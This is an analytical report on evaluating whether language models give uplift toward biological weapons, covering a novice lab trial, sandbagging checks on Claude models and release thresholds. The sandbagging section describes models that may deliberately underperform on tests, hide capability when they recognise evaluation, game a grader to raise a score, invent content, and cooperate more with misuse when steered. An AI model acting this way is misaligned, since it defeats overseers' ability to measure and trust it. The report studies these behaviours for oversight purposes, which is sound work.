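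*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the much larger trial, run by Active Site, a research non-profit. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

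Participants given access to language models could use the best ones then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The laboratory had all the necessary equipment, but participants received no protocols and had to work out which materials to use. The researchers who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

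Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, which models the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. These tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each of the five tasks.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
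| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people with models completed all three, compared with five people without them. AI use in the internet group is unlikely to explain the lack of a difference, because only four people in that group reported occasional use of AI tools, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

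The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. Participants with models succeeded about six days earlier on average, and with fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). The difference was not statistically significant when the researchers counted all participants (P = 0.059). They also tested several tasks in both sets of participants, so one P value below 0.05 could easily arise by chance.

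Success rates also don't measure partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group than of the comparison group completed each step except the final step of DNA assembly. This suggests that models helped people start the tasks and get further in them, though not necessarily finish.

### What nine successes can and cannot exclude

The trial had only nine successes, so moving one from the internet group to the model group would have reversed the result. The ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's would have risen from 0.79 to 1.23. The 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

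The trial could have missed a real benefit. Suppose the true success rates were 3.3% without models and 6.6% with them. A group of this size without models would have five or more successes about 11% of the time, and a group with models would have four or fewer about 42% of the time. Both would happen together in roughly one trial in 22, which is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

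The researchers calculated that, given the success rate in the internet group, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, at which 75 people in each group would have been enough.

The trial's results are much clearer about how often novices succeed with models. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model group, or about 21 people, would complete the core sequence. If 27% were the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes would be less than one in a million. By the usual 95% standard, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. An evaluator can therefore be confident that few such novices would have completed the sequence in eight weeks with mid-2025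 models, but not that the models made no difference.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. A modest benefit therefore seems most likely, though it is quite possible that there is none, and a tripling of the success rate is unlikely.

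This estimate is weaker evidence than the main result in one respect, because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had succeeded. It also depends on the assumption that performance on one of the five tasks is informative about performance on the others. Other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates, which suggests that the choice of version made little difference but doesn't support that assumption.

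The statistical model's direct estimate for completing the core sequence is a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.4 to conclude that models nearly triple the chance of completing it would be wrong, because the tasks were not independent. Nobody could try to produce the virus before succeeding with the cells.

### Lack of skill or bad advice?

Models that outperformed virologists on written questions gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. One common explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge. Participants could ask a model what healthy cells look like, but recognising them takes practice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

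Another is that novices did not use the models as effectively as they could have. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to find a fault. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presented evidence for a third explanation, that the models often gave wrong advice. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on DNA assembly. Participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any work by hand, and they could make those choices entirely at a computer.

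In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed for lack of manual skill. But many had requested several materials, right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. The new analysis looked at what each person used in their last attempt:

- 60 people requested materials.
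- 33 of them used the right materials.
- 29 of those also used a suitable method.
- 12 succeeded.

The success rate among people who could have succeeded was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. If all 60 had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the model group, would have completed the task, compared with the 18% who succeeded with only the internet.

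The 32% figure is probably too high, because the 29 people who got the planning right may also have been more careful in the lab, but it shows how much a model's mistakes could matter. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle poorly written requests better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

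In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio go further, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so relying on people's inexperience for protection is risky. The Active Site results partly support this view, since more than half of the novices without models learned to grow human cells, which the study's researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But success rates on the later tasks were low, which is a reason not to dismiss inexperience as a barrier. Bad advice explains some of those failures, but even with a workable approach, 17 of the 29 people failed.

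### Stand-in tasks and outdated models

All these trials use harmless stand-ins. Active Site's virus cannot reproduce by itself and is easier to make than at least some viruses that cause disease. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Novices would probably succeed less often in a real attempt, because these simplifications make the trial easier. The effect on uplift is harder to predict, because a model might help a great deal with a stage that the trial left out.

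Researchers cannot easily choose a more realistic task, because making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. No public experiment has shown whether models help people make dangerous viruses or bacteria, or keep production going long enough to make a weapon at scale.

The laboratory trials also cover only novices. Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Little uplift for novices therefore doesn't show that uplift would also be small for graduate students. For a specialist, a model is more likely to save time than to provide a new ability. Trials with expert teams would be harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at original research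 is harder to define.

Models have also improved faster than researchers can test them. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial, according to a post for METR by one of the trial's authors. A rigorous trial takes many weeks, but companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models participants had used were no longer the newest. Active Site planned a follow-up for later that year, but newer models will probably come out before those results are published too.

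Large trials are less expensive than one might expect. This one cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the VCT but less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Much of the difficulty was in the work, which took four people more than a year. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check what the cheaper tests mean. If a trial revealed a problem, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it still controlled, but not on one whose weights were already public.

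Between trials, an evaluator could ask a new model the questions that participants asked in 2025 and check whether its advice is now correct. This would cost little and use questions that real novices wrote. It could show that an obstacle in the old trial is gone, but not how many people would succeed without it, because participants with better advice would go on to steps that few reached in 2025.

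## Checking whether a model hides its ability in biology tests

A model may score low on a biology test because it lacks the ability, because it refuses to answer, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Only a lack of ability is reassuring, because users might get past a refusal, and a model that sandbags in tests could still give full help after release.

Suppose one model can solve 20 of 100 tasks and solves all 20. Another can solve 60 but refuses 30 of them and deliberately fails 10 more. Both score 20%, although the second can solve three times as many tasks.

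Sandbagging matters most when a company relies on a poor result to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with it, gives an example. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests of whether it could help state weapons programmes that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out danger. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on expert red-teaming and uplift trials, including the virology trial in which participants' protocols still contained several critical errors. A sandbagging model could produce that result by giving its users subtly bad advice.

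### Ruling out refusals and poor testing

When a model fails a task, refusal is the easiest explanation to check. Companies make "helpful-only" versions of a model, which haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the helpful-only version does well on a task that the ordinary version failed, refusals probably explain the failure. Outside testers can also make this comparison if the company gives them access to the helpful-only version.

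Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Opus 4.6, copies of the model from different points in training. Some of these were helpful-only, and Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot. The uplift trials and red-teaming took longer, so they used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. After comparing scores on the automated tests, Anthropic was confident that this version was about as capable as the released model.

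A helpful-only model can still fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing tool or a confusing prompt. Anthropic therefore gave the model search and research tools for knowledge tests, revised the prompts after studying failures, and let the model reason at length in most evaluations.

Neither helpful-only training nor reporting the highest score across snapshots rules out sandbagging, where a model gives wrong answers on purpose. Helpful-only training removes the habit of refusing, but not necessarily a tendency to sandbag. Reporting the highest score gives some protection, because the model would have to hold back in every snapshot to keep that score low. A deliberate error can look exactly like an honest one, so it is harder to detect than a refusal, which is usually obvious from the answer.

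### Reading the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic first looked for sandbagging in what the model wrote. It drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations, which cover AI research and cyberattacks as well as weapons. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version. For any evaluation that Anthropic had run on a helpful-only version, it sampled only that version's transcripts.

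Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each transcript for signs of sandbagging: refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness, and any sign that the tested model had considered doing these things. It gave a separate score for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses for every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero or a concern score of at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

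If the grader would have caught every case, finding no sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts makes a true rate above about 0.3% unlikely. At that rate, 1,000 transcripts would contain no cases only about 5% of the time. If the grader would have caught only one case in ten, the limit rises to about 3%. The sample sets hardly any limit on sandbagging that the model never mentions, because the grader saw only text.

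Anthropic accepts that an assessment like this could easily miss subtle sandbagging. It thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes stating their intention, but that the concern may grow as models become more capable.

### Comparing scores during training

A model that began to sandbag partway through training might do worse on tasks it had already mastered, even if it never wrote about holding back. Anthropic therefore compared snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different points in training on about 200 tasks, each with at least five trials on two or more snapshots. It resampled the trials and flagged a task if an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score. For example, it would flag a task if the earlier snapshot's value was 0.62 and the later one's was 0.55.

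Eight tasks met this criterion:

| Tasks | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Two on AI research | Scores were already near the maximum, and models could gain points by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Even the worst snapshot did quite well. |
| One on cyberattacks | The model had a quirk that appeared in shorter contexts and did not affect its success in longer ones. |
| Three on CBRN weapons | Later snapshots often refused. The helpful-only version did not refuse, and it scored highly. |
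| Two on CBRN weapons | Anthropic did not clearly understand the drop. A cursory investigation suggested harmless variation in behaviour. |

Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear evaluations of its own for this model, so all five CBRN tasks were presumably about biology. Five out of eight would be a surprisingly large share only if biology made up a much smaller share of the 200 tasks.

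The model very rarely refused the two unexplained tasks, so refusals cannot account for their lower scores. The cause could be sandbagging or chance. When a snapshot has as few as five trials, some tasks would meet the criterion by luck. Many more trials on the same snapshots would show whether the drop was real. Anthropic did not find these cases concerning given its other evidence, but said it would keep watching for similar drops.

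Scores also vary between models, so a single drop is weak evidence of sandbagging. On one long virology task, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89. On a similar task about a different virus, Opus 4.6 scored 0.90 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.88.

A steady score across training snapshots is weak evidence against sandbagging. Suppose a model's real ability on a task rises from 50% to 80% during training, but the model deliberately fails a growing share of its attempts. Its score could stay at 50% throughout, and comparing snapshots would not reveal the sandbagging. The comparison would also miss sandbagging that was already present in the earliest snapshot.

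### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic's third check looked inside the model. To sandbag only in tests, a model needs evaluation awareness, an internal or stated recognition that someone is testing it. If Opus 4.6 was sandbagging because it recognized the tests, weakening that recognition should raise its score.

The researchers tried this on two tasks from LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge. ProtocolQA tests whether a model understands laboratory protocols, and Cloning Scenarios tests its knowledge of molecular cloning, a standard way of copying pieces of DNA.

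They obtained the directions by contrast. To build a vector for evaluation awareness, they recorded the model's activations on a prompt that indicated a test and on a matching prompt that did not, then subtracted one from the other. To inhibit the concept, they subtracted a fixed multiple of this vector while the model ran:

`v = x(test) − x(no test)`

`x_new = x − c v`

The experiment used several kinds of vector:

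- **Evaluation awareness.** Four vectors captured contrasts such as testing versus ordinary conversation, or fiction versus reality.
- **Refusal.** Vectors for refusal tested whether the model was hiding ability on questions it treated as dangerous.
- **Controls.** Anthropic calls these vectors random, but they came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. As in the unlearning experiments, they show whether a push in any direction would have changed the answers as much.

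Inhibiting evaluation awareness or refusal had no significant effect on either task. Accuracy stayed close to that of a control run, so Anthropic found no evidence of sandbagging on LAB-Bench.

### How much the LAB-Bench result shows

The main limitation is the choice of test. Anthropic notes that LAB-Bench is not one of the dangerous-capability evaluations its policy required for Opus 4.6, although the company's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included it among the CBRN evaluations. A model that underperformed to avoid stricter safeguards would have a reason to do so on questions about weapons, but little reason on routine laboratory questions. LAB-Bench is also a weak test of the refusal vectors, because a model is unlikely to refuse questions that seem harmless.

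The steering may also have left much of the model's awareness in place, because it subtracts the same amount from the activation on every token. If the activation's component along the awareness direction is 3 on one token and 0 on another, subtracting 2 leaves 1 on the first, so some awareness remains, and −2 on the second, which had none to remove.

Anthropic measured the remaining awareness in a different test, in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. The researchers used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, on 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about being in a test. Steering nearly eliminated written statements of awareness and substantially reduced the internal signs, but the internal signs remained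 fairly common.

Counting a response as aware because of one token in 50 may exaggerate awareness. If the oracle wrongly described a test on 1% of tokens, it would misclassify about 40% of responses that contained no awareness. The blackmail scenario was also unusually contrived, which was partly why the researchers chose it. It is therefore unknown how much awareness remained during the LAB-Bench questions.

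Even if the steering had removed every sign of evaluation awareness, sandbagging might depend on some other direction. Like a linear probe, a contrast vector can pick up accidental differences between the chosen prompts, such as their tone. The contrast vectors were not SAE features, and none represented biological weapons, so the experiment provides no evidence about what the biological-weapons features in earlier Claude models do.

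The LAB-Bench experiment also did not show that the method can expose sandbagging when it is present. Researchers could test this by training a model to fail biology questions whenever it recognises a test, then checking whether the same steering restores its score. Without such a test, a null result could mean either that the model wasn't sandbagging or that the method doesn't work.

A small effect could also go unnoticed. For a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a rise of 3 or 4 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

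These limits make a null result weaker evidence that a model isn't sandbagging. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a model sandbags on dangerous biology. She expects a null result 95% of the time if it isn't sandbagging and, because of these limits, 75% of the time if it is. By Bayes' rule, a null result should lower her estimate to about 8%. If she used a proven method on the weapons-related evaluations themselves, a sandbagging model might produce a null result only 20% of the time, and that result would lower her estimate to about 2%.

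### Why steering increased cooperation with misuse

The same kind of steering had a clearer effect in Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, in which one model simulates users and software tools to see how another behaves. Inhibiting the vector that distinguishes testing from conversation made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse by users and with harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The other vectors, including the controls, had much smaller effects.

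Anthropic gives two possible explanations for this result. Opus 4.6 may behave better when it recognises a test, and so could cooperate with misuse more often after release than it did in the evaluations. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then also consider this with real requests, and the evaluations would better predict its behaviour after release.

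Researchers could distinguish these readings by measuring how active the awareness direction is during real attempts at misuse. If it is about as active as in simulated attempts, it probably helps the model recognise real misuse too. If it is much less active, the audits probably overstate how often the model would refuse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a related comparison between simulated coding sessions and employees' real ones. Even when the simulations were based on real sessions, only about 30% scored at or below the median real session for signs of evaluation awareness, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two kinds of session were alike. The model's activations therefore differ somewhat between simulated and real sessions, but ordinary coding sessions do not show what happens when someone asks for help with a weapon.

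For biology, this finding matters more for tests of safeguards than for tests of ability. If recognising a test makes a model refuse more often, red-teaming the release version will make its refusals look more reliable than they are. This problem affects trials that use a helpful-only version less, because that version rarely refuses.

### Checks on later Claude models

Anthropic continued to grade transcripts after Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, it sampled 597 transcripts from biological evaluations of a helpful-only version and 403 from other evaluations of the final model. It used the helpful-only version for biology because ordinary versions often refuse, which lowers their scores.

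The sample for Opus 4.8 contained 780 transcripts: 500 from automated tests for CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, 40 from a test for CB-2, which concerns novel ones, and 240 about AI research. Mythos Preview graded them all, and researchers reviewed the five with the most worrying scores, all from one biology task. In four, the helpful-only model struggled with requirements that were hard to satisfy together. In the fifth, it wrote a trivial line of code hundreds of times before correcting itself. Anthropic found no clear signs of deliberate sandbagging.

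In one of the four transcripts about conflicting requirements, the model reasoned that a grader could check one requirement more easily than the other, so it prioritized that requirement to try to raise its score. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look more capable than it is, as well as less capable.

Anthropic also steered Opus 4.8 against evaluation awareness, but it reports the effects on behavioural audits, not on biology tests. Neither the sandbagging section nor the steering section of the Opus 4.8 card describes an internal check on a biology evaluation. The audit results are harder to interpret than those for Opus 4.6 because steering in every direction measurably reduced the quality of the model's output, and the controls changed its behaviour in the same way as the awareness vectors, though mostly by less.

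Relying on transcripts alone looks increasingly risky. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. This figure is an average over training, so it may not describe the final model, and Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also reports significant rates of awareness of being evaluated, which the model does not always state.

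Hidden ability also matters more as models approach a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It based that conclusion partly on the model's weakness at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors, and a sandbagging model could fake both weaknesses.

SAE features might allow a more direct check by showing whether a model had information that contradicted its answer. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave an automated investigator access to the features active on transcripts that had already raised concerns. In one case, a user asked the model to describe an image that was missing, and the model invented a description. The model never mentioned the missing image in its reasoning, but a feature for missing attachments was active during that reasoning.

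An evaluator could look for similar conflicts when a model answers biology questions incorrectly. She would first need to know how often the same features are active during honest mistakes. She would also need other evidence of intent, because Anthropic notes that the dishonesty it found this way was not necessarily strategic.

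## Weighing internal evidence against uplift tests in a release decision

For a company like Anthropic, a release decision is mostly a choice of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model that reaches either one needs stronger protections, but Anthropic may still release it.

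| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Novel weapons that could do at least about as much harm as COVID-19 |
| Users | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Help from the model | It significantly helps them make or obtain the weapon and deploy it | It replaces a specialist of whom the world has only a few hundred |
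| Anthropic's plan | "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers, vetting of exempt users, red-teaming and security for the model's weights | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on specific threats |

Both thresholds describe what people could do with the model, so they are thresholds for uplift. For CB-2, Anthropic also fixes the baseline as what the team could have done with the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline were instead the many capable chatbots people can already use, each new model might add little, even if all of them together had made an attack much easier.

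### How the novel-weapons threshold changed

In the February 2026 version of the policy, the novel-weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. On May 26, Anthropic changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, saying the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about.

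The new threshold requires more help from the model than the February version did, but it also covers less damaging weapons. The February version required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas the current one requires consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic therefore relaxed the threshold in one way and tightened it in another, although the relaxation has probably mattered more so far.

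In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but also that without safeguards it could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the February wording of the threshold, the second judgement would have settled everything except how destructive the weapons could be. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic also accepts in its August risk report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift without meeting the new threshold.

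There is a reasonable case for the new wording. "Significantly help" is vague, since even a good literature search tool does that for a team of experts, and red-teamers can more easily judge whether a model could do a specialist's job. But a model could also make a team much more likely to succeed by speeding up its existing specialist rather than replacing one. An evaluator should therefore ask how much uplift a model gives as well as whether it crosses CB-2, and should not treat "below CB-2" in February and in September as the same finding.

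### What Anthropic's decisions rest on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets out the evidence for both thresholds. For known weapons, the most direct evidence is a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for people with Claude Opus 4. The average score with Opus 4 was 2.53 times the internet-only average, slightly below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold for ASL-3.

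Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger protections anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. The trial's uncertainty supports that choice. Anthropic reports the 63% as accurate to within 13 percentage points, so the true score could be from 50% to 76%. That is about 2 to 3 times the control group's score, a range that includes 2.8 times. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

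Anthropic did not repeat this trial for Opus 4.6. It required ASL-3 for any model at least about as capable as Opus 4, and reserved the expensive trials for weaker models that might need less protection. Applying CB-1 to its strongest models is therefore more a cautious assumption than a finding. In its public summaries of recent models, Anthropic (2026) says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1.

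For novel weapons, the February report lists several kinds of evidence about Opus 4.6:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions about creative engineering of harmless biological agents | 0.60, against 0.14 for people with PhDs |
| Difficult problems in analysing biological data | 0.62, against 0.57 for people |
| Six computational biology tasks | Above the lower threshold on all six and the upper threshold on three |
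| Trial in which experts wrote virology protocols | Several critical failures per protocol |
| Trial in which experts wrote reports on novel biological workflows | Some reports concerned some experts, but none concerned all of them |
| Two days of expert red-teaming | Faster and broader research, but few original insights and poor strategic judgement |

The tests with people look more reassuring than the automated tests, which look worrying. Anthropic gave more weight to the tests with people, and still does. Mythos 5.1 made modest gains on the automated tests, but Anthropic concluded that it was below CB-2 because red-teamers found its original ideas weak and its strategic judgement and technical calibration poor. Opus 5.5 performed similarly and had the same weaknesses. It sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on abstracts, and it made scientific errors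 that users without the relevant expertise did not notice.

Anthropic assessed some other models by comparison. It judged Opus 5 by whether it posed more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5. It placed Sonnet 5.5 below CB-2 because Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 and generally more capable, and it ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 before comparing it with stronger models. These comparisons save a great deal of expert time, but if the red-teamers underestimated one leading model, the conclusions about several others could be wrong too.

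Anthropic doesn't base a model's safeguards solely on which thresholds it crosses. The company places both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 between the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, but Opus 5.5 has broader biology safeguards, including limits on help with dual-use research.

The case for releasing these models also assumes that the safeguards are running. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with models. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic had overlooked these platforms when it rated the risk from its models as "very low" in February, and it has since changed that rating to "low". Uplift trials and studies of features would not have found the gap, because they examine the model and not where its classifiers are deployed.

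### Does any developer count a feature as evidence?

None of the evidence in the February tables comes from features, probes or other measurements of activations. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic divides its chemical and biological evaluations into tests run with people and automated tests. It puts its analyses of the model's internals and its check for sandbagging in the alignment assessment, which concerns whether the model behaves as intended. So Anthropic, which published the biological-weapons feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, does not cite such features as evidence of capability.

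In a post about the February policy, Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own first version, and that some companies have added comparable classifiers for biological weapons. Google also uses probes as monitors in Gemini. But the three companies may still set different capability thresholds, or disagree about whether a red-teamer's opinion, a test score or a feature is enough to show that a model has crossed one.

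### Who checks the conclusion

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and contains redactions that matter to the assessment. A model could therefore reach CB-2 without triggering that requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but The Next Web reports that the trust has not done so.

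Anthropic has voluntarily sought some outside review. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about automated research. It published one review of the text it first received and another written in anticipation of Anthropic's revisions, so readers can see what changed. A comparable review of the biological evidence would be especially useful, because much of that evidence is expert opinion about conversations the public cannot read.

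In September 2026, a group of outside reviewers assessed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model was unlikely to cross CB-2. They objected to how much the conclusion depended on the subjective judgements of a small number of people, possibly fewer than ten, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. If each expert has an even chance of finding a dangerous ability that a model has, three experts would all miss it one time in eight, and ten would all miss it about one time in a thousand. These figures assume that the experts work independently, and a miss would be more likely if they shared blind spots.

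The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, gave the model too few resources to show its full ability. They estimated that the human comparison group had two to ten times as much. The CB-2 conclusion, however, depended more on the experts than on this test. The reviewers most criticized the lack of a published third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk, since Anthropic had given outsiders a nearly final version of the model to assess other kinds of risk. They called for more experts, new automated tests and independent access to the unpublished data, but not for evidence from the model's internals.

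Common standards would make outside review easier. The 2026 policy recommends that any developer at CB-1, across the industry, make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge these arguments, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good one. The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose would give companies a common unit for uplift. But Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 comes from scores on written plans, and a trial that counts successful experiments could give a very different ratio for the same model. To share a threshold, companies would also need to use the same task, control group and type of participant.

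Risk ratings also need common definitions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts that a strict definition separates "very low" risk from "low" or "medium" risk. Without one, outsiders can question Anthropic's reasoning but cannot easily show that a rating is wrong.

### How far each kind of evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much weight to give a feature relative to an uplift trial. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that a model gives dangerous uplift. A feature for biological weapons exists in 99% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones. A trial finds uplift for 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

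| Finding | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature found | 0.99 / 0.95 = 1.04 | 0.26 | 21% |
| Trial finds uplift | 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Both | 1.04 × 6 = 6.25 | 1.56 | 61% |

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that having the feature doesn't make a positive trial more likely, either among dangerous models or among safe ones. The feature adds one percentage point with or without a trial result.

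Failing to find the feature is only weak evidence that a model is safe if the search misses many features that exist. With the same numbers as before, 1% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones lack the feature. If researchers could find every feature that exists, failing to find this one would divide the odds that the model is dangerous by five and lower the probability from 20% to about 5%. But if the search misses 40% of them, about the share of London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found no feature, it will fail to find the feature in 40.6% of dangerous models and 43% of safe ones. The probability then falls only to 19%.

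A trial that finds no uplift can also be weak evidence that a model is safe. Active Site's trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds that novices would complete the core tasks. If a model counts as dangerous when it doubles those odds, such a trial would find no uplift for about 64% of dangerous models. It would also find none for about 95% of safe models, assuming a 5% false positive rate. Finding no uplift would therefore lower a 20% estimated chance that a model is dangerous to about 14%.

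### How sure an evaluator needs to be

Whether any of these changes should affect the decision depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards would be 20 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are worthwhile when:

`20 × p > 1 × (1 − p)`

Requiring the safeguards is justified whenever p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. An evaluator who starts at 20% should therefore require them even before seeing any trial results. Neither finding the feature nor a positive trial changes that, though a positive trial could affect a more drastic decision, such as whether to withhold the model altogether.

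To justify removing the safeguards, a result would have to lower her estimate below 4.8%. A negative trial result could do this only if it were more than five times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If 95% of safe models get a negative result, fewer than 19% of dangerous ones can, so the trial needs more than an 81% chance of detecting dangerous uplift. Active Site's trial had a much lower chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

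This calculation helps explain why a company might assume that its strongest models have reached CB-1 and run trials only on weaker ones. It also shows how misreading a feature search could lead the evaluator to drop safeguards she should keep. The mistaken estimate of about 5% is very close to the threshold for dropping them, while the corrected estimate of 19% is well above it.

### What would make internal evidence more telling

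Internal evidence would count for more if it differed more between dangerous and safe models. For example, a pattern of activations that appeared in 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would change the estimate as much as the positive trial did. A feature for accurate technical statements might distinguish dangerous models from safe ones better than a feature for the whole topic of biological weapons.

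Researchers would need models with known abilities to find out how often such a pattern appears. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are a good start. A useful internal measure would detect hazardous knowledge in the unfiltered model and in the one with circuit breaking, where the knowledge is only suppressed, but not in the filtered models. Researchers could then tell whether a low WMDP-bio score means that the knowledge is missing or suppressed, which they can't tell from the score alone.

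Evaluators should also choose the measure before seeing how the models perform. If they tried 10,000 measures on ten models, each no better than a coin toss, about ten of the measures would classify every model correctly by luck. The chosen measure would also need to work on new models from other developers.

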